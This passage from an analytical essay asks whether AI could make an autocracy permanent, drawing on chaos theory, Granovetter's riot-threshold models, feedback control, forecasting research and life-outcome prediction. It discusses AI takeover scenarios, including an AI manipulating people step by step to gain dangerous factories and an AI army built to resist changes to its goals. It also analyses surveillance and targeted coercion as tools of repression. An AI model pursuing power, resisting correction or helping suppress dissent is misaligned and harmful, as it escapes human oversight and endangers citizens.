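| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces, so applying more intelligence to forecasting brings diminishing returns. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precisely made discs might still predict the ball after eight bounces, when a human could not. He argues that it could never get past 12, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that fixing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain.

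That puts the quantum limit too low. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, a rough calculation from the uncertainty principle gives about 22 bounces. In practice, the vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and discs would probably make the forecast fail much sooner. The correction makes little difference to Heninger's argument, since the player would need to be about ten million times more precise to gain the extra ten bounces.

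### Whether a society is chaotic

Applying the formula to a country requires knowing its $\lambda$, which nobody has measured for any country. Measuring it directly would mean starting two almost identical societies and watching how fast they diverged, but there is only one of each society.

How far ahead a ruler could predict depends heavily on how fast small disturbances grow. Suppose a small disturbance in national politics doubled in size every month. A ruler who could measure the state of the country to within 1% could predict about seven months ahead, and one who measured it a hundred times more accurately could predict about 13 months ahead. If the doubling took five years, the same two rulers could predict about 33 and 66 years ahead. Both doubling times are invented, and no evidence shows which is closer to the truth. Some parts of a society can probably be predicted further ahead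 than others. Demographers can say roughly how many pensioners a country will have in 20 years, but nobody can say what its stock market will do next month.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, looks for evidence of chaos at every scale from molecules to nations, although they say they have little expertise on societies. The clearest social example they found is road traffic, which flows somewhat like a fluid and can vary chaotically. Some researchers have reported chaos in financial markets, but Heninger and Johnson are sceptical because markets depend on so many variables that chaos is hard to distinguish from random noise. They think it more useful to call markets anti-inductive, meaning that when traders discover a pattern, they exploit it and it disappears. They leave it to historians to judge whether one person can change the course of history, as a small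 error can grow large in a chaotic system. They find it plausible that societies behave chaotically in some circumstances and predictably in others.

The evidence of chaos is better for individual brains. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, and during an epileptic seizure the uncertainty about a brain's electrical state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. If it were, with a doubling time of half a second, even a measurement accurate to one part in a million couldn't predict the brain's detailed activity after ten seconds. But secret police usually need to predict something less detailed, such as whether a general would join a coup. That can depend on a grudge he has held for ten years, which is much more stable than the firing of his neurons.

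Chaos in the brain also affects whether a dictator could be preserved as software. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that an uploaded mind would not behave as the original would have. This may matter less to a ruler who wants his goals preserved, because small accidents would have changed his own thoughts just as much if he had lived. He only needs a copy that tends to judge cases as he would. The paper's more serious point is that chaos could make it much harder, or even impossible, to build a working copy of a brain on an ordinary computer.

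The AI Impacts page also gives reasons to be cautious about the argument that chaos limits prediction. Chaos is hard to prove in a system with many variables, and people can sometimes redesign a chaotic system so that it behaves predictably, as traffic engineers already try to do with roads. The page cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests, cities and societies tend to be simpler than those that grow unplanned. A powerful government could make its country easier to predict by closing independent organisations and moving people into standard jobs and housing. It could also correct disturbances as they appeared, without a long-range forecast.

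### How one person can decide a revolt

A simple model of crowds suggests more directly that revolts are hard to predict. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. An angry man with nothing to lose has a lower threshold than a respectable shopkeeper.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with the first person, because nobody would be willing to be the second rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers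 would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

In mathematical terms, let $r(t)$ be the share of the crowd that is rioting at step $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share whose thresholds are $x$ or lower. Then

$$r(t+1)=F[r(t)],$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r)=r$. The sudden jump does not depend on evenly spaced thresholds. Take a very large crowd whose thresholds form a bell curve with an average of 25%. If their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 12.2 percentage points, the equation gives a riot that stalls at between 5% and 6% of the crowd. At 12.3 points almost everyone joins.

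Unlike a chaotic system, Granovetter's crowd always settles into a final state. Anyone who knew all the thresholds could calculate that state exactly. In pinball, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by the same small amount. With a crowd, better measurement might not help the ruler at all until it was precise enough to show whether there was a gap in the thresholds, and then the ruler could fully predict the outcome.

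Real people are less consistent than the people in this model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members occasionally joined too early or held back when they would normally have joined. The average error rate was about 3%. In groups of 100, thresholds were set close to the tipping point, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people were slightly erratic, the riots spread to the whole group within about 25 steps, because someone eventually joined early wherever a riot would otherwise have stalled. This took about ten steps in groups of 1,000, but the outcome remained hard to predict in groups of ten.

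Erratic behaviour also produced riots that Granovetter's version didn't predict. His version predicted no riot in groups with too few people willing to start one, but in the simulations someone in such a group occasionally acted first for no good reason and set off the others. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation, and suggest that it may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Their simulations show only that this explanation is possible.

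If real crowds resemble the simulated ones, a ruler could forecast some mass uprisings from the general mood, without knowing any one person's threshold. Palace coups would be harder to forecast because they involve few people and depend heavily on who those people are, though a dozen generals are much easier to watch than a million citizens.

### Whether a ruler could read the thresholds

The people whose thresholds matter most have good reason to hide them, so neither the ruler nor other opponents know how many people would join a protest. The economist Timur Kuran, whose work Macy and Evtushenko cite, used this idea, called preference falsification, to explain why the Iranian revolution and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised so many people. A person's threshold depends partly on how much he dislikes the regime, which he conceals, and partly on how much he fears punishment.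 As a crowd grows, the police are less likely to arrest any one member. Once a few thousand people have marched unharmed, those who were slightly more afraid can join them, so opposition that had existed for years becomes visible within days.

A ruler with far better surveillance would have an advantage over an opinion pollster, because people can easily lie in a survey but would find it harder to hide for years what they read, whom they meet and what they say at home.

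In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, Curtis Yarvin, a political blogger who favours monarchy, argues against people who fear that an AI could take over the world by reasoning alone. He borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which someone wants to know the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has ever seen. A brilliant AI could study portraits of the Emperor's relatives and their DNA, but his doctor would always get a more accurate answer with a pair of calipers. A government is in the doctor's position, because it can install cameras, read messages and question anyone it likes. The example is therefore a reason to expect AI to be more useful to a ruler than to a plotter with little access to the world.

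Even complete surveillance would record only what people say and do. A threshold describes what someone would do in a situation that has not yet happened, and many people probably don't know their own. Thresholds can also change overnight if the price of bread doubles or the police shoot a child. The ruler would also need to know who can see whom, because people react to the rioters around them. Granovetter warned that when a crowd is finely balanced, its social ties may matter more than its members' preferences (quoted in Macy and Evtushenko). Once dissidents learn what the police are looking for, they will stop doing it, much as traders erase a price pattern by trading on it.

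A ruler probably could not measure thresholds accurately enough to forecast a finely balanced revolt. In the crowd of 100, misjudging one person's threshold by one can change the forecast from 100 rioters to one. But the ruler may not need such a forecast to prevent a revolt, because a riot in Granovetter's model reaches everyone only if the chain of thresholds is unbroken. He needs to break the chain only once, preferably near the beginning, and a rough idea of who the likely instigators are could be enough for that.

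### Problems that are too easy or too hard

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the commentator Richard Hanania makes a broader argument that does not rely on chaos. He says extra intelligence doesn't help with problems that are easy enough or hard enough. Someone who already understands 5 × 5 gains nothing on that problem by being smarter. His hard example is how the United States might bring democracy to China. He thinks a person with an IQ of 120 would give a more sensible answer than one with an IQ of 80, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 would improve on 120. He also argues that no amount of intelligence could achieve some goals, such as persuading Xi Jinping to resign and dream of playing American football.

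Hanania suspects that most problems are either too easy or too hard for intelligence to matter. He thinks people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow band of tasks that some humans can do and others can't, such as graduating from college. Heninger and Johnson make the same distinction and give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that is too easy.

Hanania calls himself a novice on AI and says his confidence in the essay is "pretty low". He offers no measurements of how answers to political questions improve with intelligence, though researchers do measure forecasting skill. Even if people with IQs of 120 and 160 did equally well at something, that would be weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range, because the difference between those two people may be too small to matter.

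Hanania also draws on *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. As he understands their argument, complex systems are impossible to model in practice because the number of interactions grows exponentially as variables are added. He gives the example of a party, where three guests form three pairs and six guests form 15. The number of pairs among $n$ people is $n(n-1)/2$, so a country of 80 million has about 3.2 thousand trillion pairs. But the number of pairs grows only with the square of the population, which is far slower than exponential growth. The number of possible groups does grow exponentially, and 50 people can form more than a thousand trillion groups.

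A system can have an enormous number of parts and still be predictable. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, yet an engineer who knows its temperature and pressure can predict how it will respond to heating or compression, because the motions of individual molecules average out. Some facts about societies average out too, which is why an insurer can estimate next year's car accidents without modelling individual drivers. If Granovetter is right, revolts don't average out this way, because one person's decision can spread through a whole crowd. The argument from complexity must therefore also assume that interactions between people magnify small differences instead of cancelling them out. That assumption is plausible for revolts but false for many other things a government wants to predict.

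Hanania also cites human attempts at modelling. He says that during the Covid pandemic epidemiologists could predict little more than that cases would rise and fall in waves, and that they failed when they tried to be precise. Their difficulties show how hard the task is, but they had patchy data and human abilities, and the dispute is about what better data and greater abilities would achieve.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, thinks the main obstacle is putting plans into practice. He says people already know what a good water system looks like, though an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that AGI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. According to Fukuyama, these cities lack good systems because residents don't want to pay for them, water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't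 want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also profit from reselling water. He says a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

His point is about economic growth, but it is also a strong objection to the idea that an AI adviser could make a ruler secure, since the ruler would still depend on people to act on its advice. Gray Mirror adds that an AI working through people can use only messages they understand and don't dismiss as strange, so its influence depends on their intelligence as well as its own.

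The objection is much weaker against an automated state. Most of Fukuyama's obstacles are people who refuse to cooperate, and such a state would rarely need their cooperation. An armed gang that can intimidate a city's water department would have little chance against an army of machines that obey the government. Fukuyama also points out that inventors have to work by trial and error, because no simulation fully captures the material world. Methods of repression also have to be tested in the real world, but a government can try a new one in a single province before using it everywhere.

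### The objection that these arguments prove too much

Critics reply that the same reasoning would rule out much of what humans have already done. People cannot predict chaotic systems either, and they are much less intelligent than a superintelligence. Yet they have travelled to the moon and learned to survive in Antarctica, as one commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out. They did this by finding regularities they could rely on, such as the laws of orbital motion, and by protecting themselves from what they could not predict, for example by building warm huts to withstand the weather.

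Heninger anticipates this objection in his post *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He explains that some people play much better than others because experts catch the ball on the flippers, then aim for ramps that score points and bring it back, keeping it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the post think this explanation undermines his argument. One quotes the writer Gwern, who says professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired. Heninger calculated a limit on how long anyone can predict a ball that bounces freely between discs, not on how many points a player can score.

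The critics are right about this, and their objection applies to dictatorships too. The Kim family has kept power in North Korea for more than 70 years with no special ability to predict the future, so unpredictability alone isn't enough to bring a regime down quickly. But this doesn't show that a regime could last for thousands of years, because an unforeseen event might still end it.

Critics sometimes attack stronger conclusions than Heninger and Johnson draw. The two agree that many tasks leave ample room above human ability, and that intelligence remains useful even in chaotic systems. AI Impacts also considers it unlikely that humans assisted by narrower AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. Chaos does rule out a long and delicate chain of manipulation, because such a plan would depend at some point on something that nobody can predict. In AI Impacts' example, an AI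 says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a sequence of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI in possession of dangerous factories.

How much a superintelligence could improve a ruler's predictions depends on how many patterns humans have yet to discover. Gray Mirror argues that very few remain, since the smartest people have already found most of them. Chess is a counterexample, because people had studied it for centuries and computers have still outplayed the best of them since 1997. Hanania would answer that a chess program can practise on an exact copy of the game, but nobody has such a copy of society.

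Physicists have found regularities even in turbulent fluids, whose details are unpredictable, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find others that humans have missed. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many such patterns exist in politics, so it is equally hard to justify confidence that AI could or could not predict a society much better than humans do.

### Seizing power and keeping it

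Hanania, Yarvin, Heninger and Johnson all considered whether an AI could take power from humans. Some of their arguments apply differently to a government that already rules.

According to Hanania, an AI planning to take over the world could not trust its model of the world without testing it, and could not test it properly without already controlling the world. A government already controls its country, so it can raise a tax, close a newspaper or arrest a union leader and compare the result with the model's prediction. It could test the model often on common events, since a large country may have thousands of local protests a year. But it could not test the model on its own overthrow, so it would have to learn from the fall of other governments. Geddes and her colleagues found only 280 autocratic regimes in 65 years, none of which had superintelligent AI.

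Hanania also argues that an AI seeking power would face harder opponents at every step, and that a slower takeover would give humans more time to respond. Once a government is established, its opponents are the ones who have to plan a takeover in a society they cannot predict. Chaos limits their forecasts as well as the government's, and they have less information and fewer chances to experiment.

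To keep power permanently, a government has to survive every crisis, including those nobody could have forecast, whereas a plot to seize power has to succeed only once. If such a crisis occurs once a decade on average, a government with a 99% chance of surviving each one would probably last for centuries, and one with a 99.9% chance would probably last for millennia. Chaos may explain why nobody can predict when the next crisis will come, but how long the regime lasts also depends on how well it copes with crises it did not foresee.

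## Controlling a society without predicting it

A regime can stay in power without knowing what its country will be like in fifty years, but it has to notice trouble and deal with it while it is still small. Engineers call this feedback control. They measure a system often and correct small deviations from the state they want. A cyclist can't predict which way she will be leaning a minute from now, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it starts. Feedback control is the best reply to the argument from chaos because it works on some systems that nobody can predict.

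### Taming an unstable system

A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, moves chaotically when it swings hard, but vibrating its support up and down at the right frequency can keep it balanced upside down. David Acheson and Tom Mullin did this in 1993 with double and even triple pendulums, which wobbled back upright after being pushed about 40 degrees off the vertical (Futility Closet, *Kapitza's Pendulum*, 2016). The method requires no measurement, because the vibration makes the upright position stable. Acheson's *A pendulum theorem* proves that it works for any number of linked pendulums. However, a rope, which is like a chain with infinitely many links, would need an infinitely high frequency.

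Expert pinball players keep the ball out of the region where its motion is chaotic, so they don't have to predict its path there. Similarly, a government that bans large gatherings doesn't have to predict how one would end.

Other systems need constant attention. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but they have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow.

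*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced a general method for steering a chaotic system with very small pushes. Such a system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns. It passes close to each one from time to time but never stays, because the patterns are all unstable. The operator chooses a pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and makes a tiny adjustment at every step to keep it there. The operator doesn't need the system's equations and can learn how it moves near the pattern from records of its past behaviour.

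*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) reported that experimenters had used this and related methods on a vibrating metal ribbon, lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. All of these are far simpler than a country, and the review described the control of patterns in systems spread out over space as an open question.

Ott and his colleagues point out that chaos can even help the controller, because small pushes have large effects. In a society, it could help the regime's opponents for the same reason.

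### A worked example

A simple formula that ecologists use as a model of animal populations shows how the method works:

$$x_{t+1}=r\,x_t(1-x_t).$$

Here $x$ is the population as a share of its maximum, and $r$ sets how fast it grows. At $r=3.9$ the population fluctuates chaotically. It would stay constant at $x^*=1-1/r\approx 0.744$, but this balance is unstable. Each step makes a small deviation from $x^*$ about 1.9 times as large and reverses its sign.

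Now suppose a controller can change $r$ a little at each step. If $d_t$ is the deviation from $x^*$ and $\Delta r_t$ is the change in $r$, then for small deviations

$$d_{t+1}\approx -1.9\,d_t+0.19\,\Delta r_t.$$

The right-hand side is zero when $\Delta r_t$ is about ten times $d_t$, so if $x$ is too high by 0.01, the controller raises $r$ from 3.9 to 4.0 for one step.

| Step | Deviation with $r$ fixed at 3.9 | Deviation with control |
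|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.019 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.035 | −0.00001 |
| 3 | −0.072 | less than a millionth |
| 4 | 0.117 | less than a millionth |

Control keeps the population near 0.744 indefinitely, and the corrections soon become almost too small to notice. Without it, even a measurement accurate to sixteen decimal places would give a useful forecast for only about 70 steps.

### How control fails

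Measurement error does much less harm here than in forecasting. If the controller misjudges $x$ by up to 0.001, the population stays within about 0.002 of the target. The error doesn't build up, because the controller takes a new measurement at every step. In a forecast, the same error would grow past 0.1 in about eight steps.

A limit on the size of corrections is more serious. If the controller can change $r$ by no more than 0.1, it can cancel a deviation of 0.01 in one step and gradually bring back one of about 0.02, but larger deviations escape its control. In the method of Ott and his colleagues, the operator then waits for the system to wander back. If the population visited every part of its range equally often, it would come within 0.01 of the target about once every 45 steps. Waiting is acceptable in a laboratory, but a government that loses control of its capital may not get another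 chance.

The method can fail completely if measurements are delayed. If each measurement arrives one step late, the original rule makes things worse, because the deviation has changed sign by then. The controller can still succeed by lowering $r$ by about five times the old deviation, but halving an error then takes about 27 steps. Claussen (2002) showed in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems* that with a delay of $\tau$ steps, the unmodified method fails if deviations grow by a factor of more than $1+1/\tau$ per step. The limit is 2 for a delay of one step, so a system with a growth factor of 1.9 is barely controllable. A delay of two steps lowers the limit to 1.5, so the method can't control that system.

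*Poincaré-based control of delayed measured systems* (Claussen, 2007) describes improved methods that remove this limit for small deviations. A controller can work out the present state from an old measurement and a record of its own corrections since then. But any error in the measurement grows during the delay. If the measurement is five steps old, an error of 0.001 leaves the population about 0.047 off target, more than twice what the controller can recover from. Feedback control therefore still requires forecasting over the time the controller takes to react.

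Random shocks determine how long control lasts. Ott and his colleagues found that a controlled system never escapes if every shock is small enough. If large shocks are possible but rare, the system stays near its target for long periods and occasionally breaks away. A regime could fall when this happens, so its hazard rate would be the frequency of shocks too large to control.

Suppose a country suffers one random shock a day, and the regime falls the first time a shock is too large for it to correct. The table shows how long the regime would last on average if shocks follow a bell curve, and if they have a "fat tail" in which a shock twice as large is a quarter as common. Both columns start from the same risk.

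| Largest shock the regime can correct, in standard deviations of the bell curve | Bell curve | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 years | 43 years |
| 5 | 4,800 years | 68 years |
| 6 | 1.4 million years | 97 years |

If shocks follow a bell curve, a regime that gets slightly better at correcting them can last vastly longer. In forecasting, by contrast, each tenfold gain in precision extends how far ahead one can predict by only a fixed amount of time. Wars, epidemics and financial crashes, however, look less like a bell curve than a fat-tailed distribution, where extreme events are more common. In that case, a regime that can handle shocks 50% larger lasts only about twice as long. Better control of everyday unrest is therefore weak evidence that a regime could survive for thousands of years.

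### What a government can see

The worked example assumes a measurable state, a lever that is strong and fast enough, and a roughly known response to it. A government mainly needs these for a few dangers, such as a mutiny, a crowd too large for the police, or a group of officials plotting together, and not for everything its people do.

A government can count the people in a square every minute, though it can't directly observe how many others would join them. The count is more useful if the government can act on it quickly. If a protest doubles in size every day and the police take three days to mobilise, they will face a crowd eight times as large as the one they prepared for. If machines can respond within an hour, the crowd will have grown by about 3%. An automated state could have an advantage over earlier regimes just by reacting faster, even if its forecasts were no better.

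In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that a central authority can never know enough to plan an economy, because an economy depends on countless facts known only to the people on the spot. A shipping agent, for example, makes his living by knowing which ships have empty space. Planners can't collect all these facts before the facts change, but prices let people act on them anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most never learn why.

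AI would weaken this argument. Sensors and business records could show the empty space on every ship within seconds, and AI systems could process far more data than a planning ministry. But some knowledge doesn't exist until people are free to try something. Nobody knows, for example, what customers will pay for a new product until a firm offers it. Hayek's argument is therefore still a good reason to expect a centrally planned society to be poorer than it could be, but a weaker reason to expect its government to fall, since a regime can survive in a badly run economy. A regime can also leave most prices to the market, as China's does, and concentrate on watching for threats to its rule.

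James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments have simplified societies to measure them. They gave people permanent surnames so that officials could tax and conscript them, and replaced local weights and measures with standard ones. German foresters similarly replaced mixed forest with rows of a single species that were easy to count and cut. The first crop was very profitable, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had destroyed much of the life that kept the soil fertile. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved millions of people into planned villages, often on land that farmers understood much better than officials did.

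Scott's examples suggest that a government can make a society easier to control by simplifying it, but that doing so lowers output and resilience. AI could reduce these losses, because a government able to follow a complicated society in detail would have less need to simplify it.

### Having enough responses

A government also needs a suitable response to each kind of trouble. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this need as the law of requisite variety: "only variety can destroy variety" (*An Introduction to Cybernetics*, 1956, quoted by the Cybernetics Society). Suppose a controller faces $D$ kinds of disturbance and has $R$ responses. If no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, there must be at least $D/R$ different outcomes. A government with 50 responses to 1,000 kinds of disturbance would get at least 20 different outcomes, and it would need 1,000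 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law to Claude Shannon's theorem in information theory about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. On this view, a regulator's capacity limits how much disorder it can remove, however cleverly it uses that capacity.

The law only limits how uniform a small ruling group can make the outcomes when it faces millions of inventive people. The group may accept thousands of different outcomes as long as it is still in power in all of them. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that a system can survive with very few responses if its surroundings are forgiving enough. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons. Similarly, a loyal army could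 put down a food riot, a strike or a religious revolt without a separate plan for each, though it would be little use against a banking crisis.

AI could greatly increase the number of different ways a government can respond to its people. A ministry usually has to write one rule for a whole province, whereas AI officials could offer one discontented engineer a promotion, transfer another and threaten a third. A ruler with only an AI adviser might know that each engineer needed different treatment, but he would still need enough human officials to provide it.

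### When a government still needs long forecasts

In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) ask when short forecasts can substitute for long ones. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a policy in each period and loses more the further it is from the best policy for current conditions. Changing policy also causes a loss, which is greater for one large change than for several small ones with the same total. Long forecasts help because they let the decision-maker adjust gradually to a coming change in conditions. But new forecasts arrive every period, so a better forecast replaces a poor forecast of a distant event as the event approaches.

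In the 2018 working version of *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen ask how the decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of accuracy between near and distant events. Most of it goes to the next one to four periods, and very little to anything more than ten periods away, even when changing policy is very expensive. This is because their formula for the best policy gives little weight to distant forecasts. Even when changes cost so much that the decision-maker follows only about a tenth of the fluctuations in conditions, its forecast for five periods ahead gets only about 5% of the weight of present conditions.

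This supports the idea that a flexible government can manage without predicting the distant future, but two of the model's assumptions fit a dictatorship badly. Conditions in the model change independently of the decision-maker, so Millner and Heyen say its lessons apply less to large actors whose actions affect what happens next. The model also assumes that every mistake can be corrected later, but a government can't correct a mistake after it has fallen because of it.

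Flexibility is also useless for decisions that a government makes only once. The American Economic Association's article *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops halfway through the season. Similarly, a ruler who builds an AI army to resist any change to its goals can't correct those goals if he chose them badly. Making a regime permanent therefore requires more foresight than keeping it in power from year to year.

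### People watch the controller

People, unlike pendulums, can study whoever is trying to control them and change their own behaviour in response. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

In the worked example, the population stays under control as long as a change in $r$ has between about 47% and 153% of its expected effect, so the government's model of society can be quite wrong and still be good enough. But if people learn to avoid most of a policy's effect, each correction becomes too weak to stop the deviation from growing. If the policy has the opposite of its intended effect, it makes the problem worse. For example, mass arrests meant to clear the streets sometimes bring the prisoners' friends and relatives out to protest.

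A government can update its model as its opponents adapt, so the outcome depends partly on whether it learns faster than they change. AI should help it notice quickly when a tactic has stopped working. Opponents get fewer chances to experiment, but they have good reason to save their best idea for a moment when the government has no time to learn from it.

Adaptation can also help a regime. People who expect punishment often restrain themselves, so the government has fewer deviations to correct. But they also hide their opinions, which is called preference falsification, and the government then loses the early warnings that feedback control depends on. The country can therefore look more stable as the government becomes less informed about it.

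### Stopping change

A government could make its society easier to control by preventing change. New technologies give opponents new methods, and new industries create groups of people whose reactions the government has never seen. If technology, jobs and customs stayed the same for a century, the government's knowledge of its people would stay useful for much longer.

For a dominant institution with no serious rivals, the main drawback of halting research would be the lost progress. Its people would remain poorer than they could have been and would die of diseases that research might have cured. A ruler who hoped to stop his own ageing would have to allow research on ageing before stopping the rest. The government would also have only its existing technology to deal with any natural disaster.

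Stagnation also makes a society harder to model, because a controller learns how a system responds by watching it change. A government that suppressed every disturbance for a century would have little recent evidence about how its people behave in a crisis, and its model of them might be wrong without anyone noticing.

Economic stagnation is dangerous for a regime with foreign rivals. If a rival's economy grows 2% a year while the regime's doesn't grow, the rival's economy doubles relative to the regime's in 35 years and grows tenfold relative to it in about 116. If AI allowed the rival to grow 20% a year, the tenfold increase would take less than 13 years.

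Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603, are a partial precedent. In the 1630s they banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and allowed only limited foreign trade. Their regime lasted more than 260 years, and cities and commerce grew considerably under it. It fell within 15 years of the arrival of American steam warships in 1853. The shoguns' restrictions had left them unable to match the foreigners' weapons, but a shortage of money and powerful domestic opponents also contributed to their fall.

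A regime with advanced AI might be able to stop technological change in the rest of society while still improving its military. Loyal AI systems could carry on weapons research in closed laboratories while everyone else lived with old technology. The regime would give up less this way than under complete stagnation if machines already did most of the country's work, because it would depend less on an inventive population. But it would still have to update its AI systems to use the new technology, and each update could unintentionally change their goals.

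## Measured returns to skill in forecasting, leadership and persuasion

A government that relies on feedback control can get by with short-term forecasts, but it still has to make them, choose good policies and persuade people. Researchers have measured how well people and machines do these things, and in some cases how much they improve with more skill, data or computing power.

### How far ahead experts can see

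The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing whether experts can predict politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated how likely something, such as a country's defence spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same. The average expert did about as well as random guessing. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better. Specialists were no more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, and Tetlock concluded that extra knowledge soon stops improving forecasts.

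The experts' forecasts also became less accurate the further ahead they looked. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy fell close to chance by about five years out.

Skill mattered more over shorter periods. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They called the most accurate few per cent "superforecasters". Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

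If politics behaves like a chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by the same amount, which makes a fivefold gain in range surprisingly large. Someone who could forecast 60 days ahead by measuring to one part in ten would need to measure to one part in 100,000 to forecast 300 days ahead. Superforecasters mostly read the same news as everyone else, so their data can't have been that much better. The ordinary forecasters were probably well short of any limit that chaos sets.

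The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from intelligence, because superforecasters also practised, worked in teams and revised their forecasts often. If another improvement let people forecast five times further ahead again, a four-year forecast would be as reliable as an ordinary person's 60-day forecast. Nobody knows whether such an improvement is possible.

### Predicting individual lives

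A ruler who wants to identify future plotters has to predict what individuals will do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well research teams could predict individual lives under ordinary conditions. Its Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. For each of 4,242 families, the teams received up to 12,942 pieces of information that interviewers had collected by the time the child was nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

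Salganik and his colleagues scored each prediction $\hat y_i$ against the true outcome $y_i$ by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average outcome among the families whose results the teams had seen. A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Guessing the average for every family scores 0.

The best scores among 160 teams were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for the child's school grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes (the child's perseverance, eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took job training). A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average. A simple model did almost as well using just the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome.

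The teams used very different methods but mostly made errors on the same families. Their predictions were worst for children whose grades were unusually high or low, and for families that went through an eviction or a job loss. Secret police may have the same difficulty, because they are also looking for unusual people.

More computing power didn't help much either. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict. Even for the most predictable ones, the winning method was usually only slightly more accurate than a very simple one. The models came from standard software libraries, so newer AI methods might do better.

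In an account of the original challenge from Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, its co-organiser Sara McLanahan said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of school grades had failed. They divide the expected error into two parts:

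$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big].$$

Here $X$ is everything the forecaster knows about a person, $Y$ is what happens and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. The first term is irreducible error, which exists because people with the same $X$ have different outcomes. The second is learning error, which exists because the forecaster hasn't worked out the average outcome for each $X$. A superintelligence could reduce learning error, but it would have the same irreducible error as any other forecaster with the same data.

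The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. Bella did badly at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. No survey could have recorded this when she was nine. Another child did better than predicted because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, and nobody had asked about neighbours. Charles had a terrible term because he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother noticed and sent him back upstairs.

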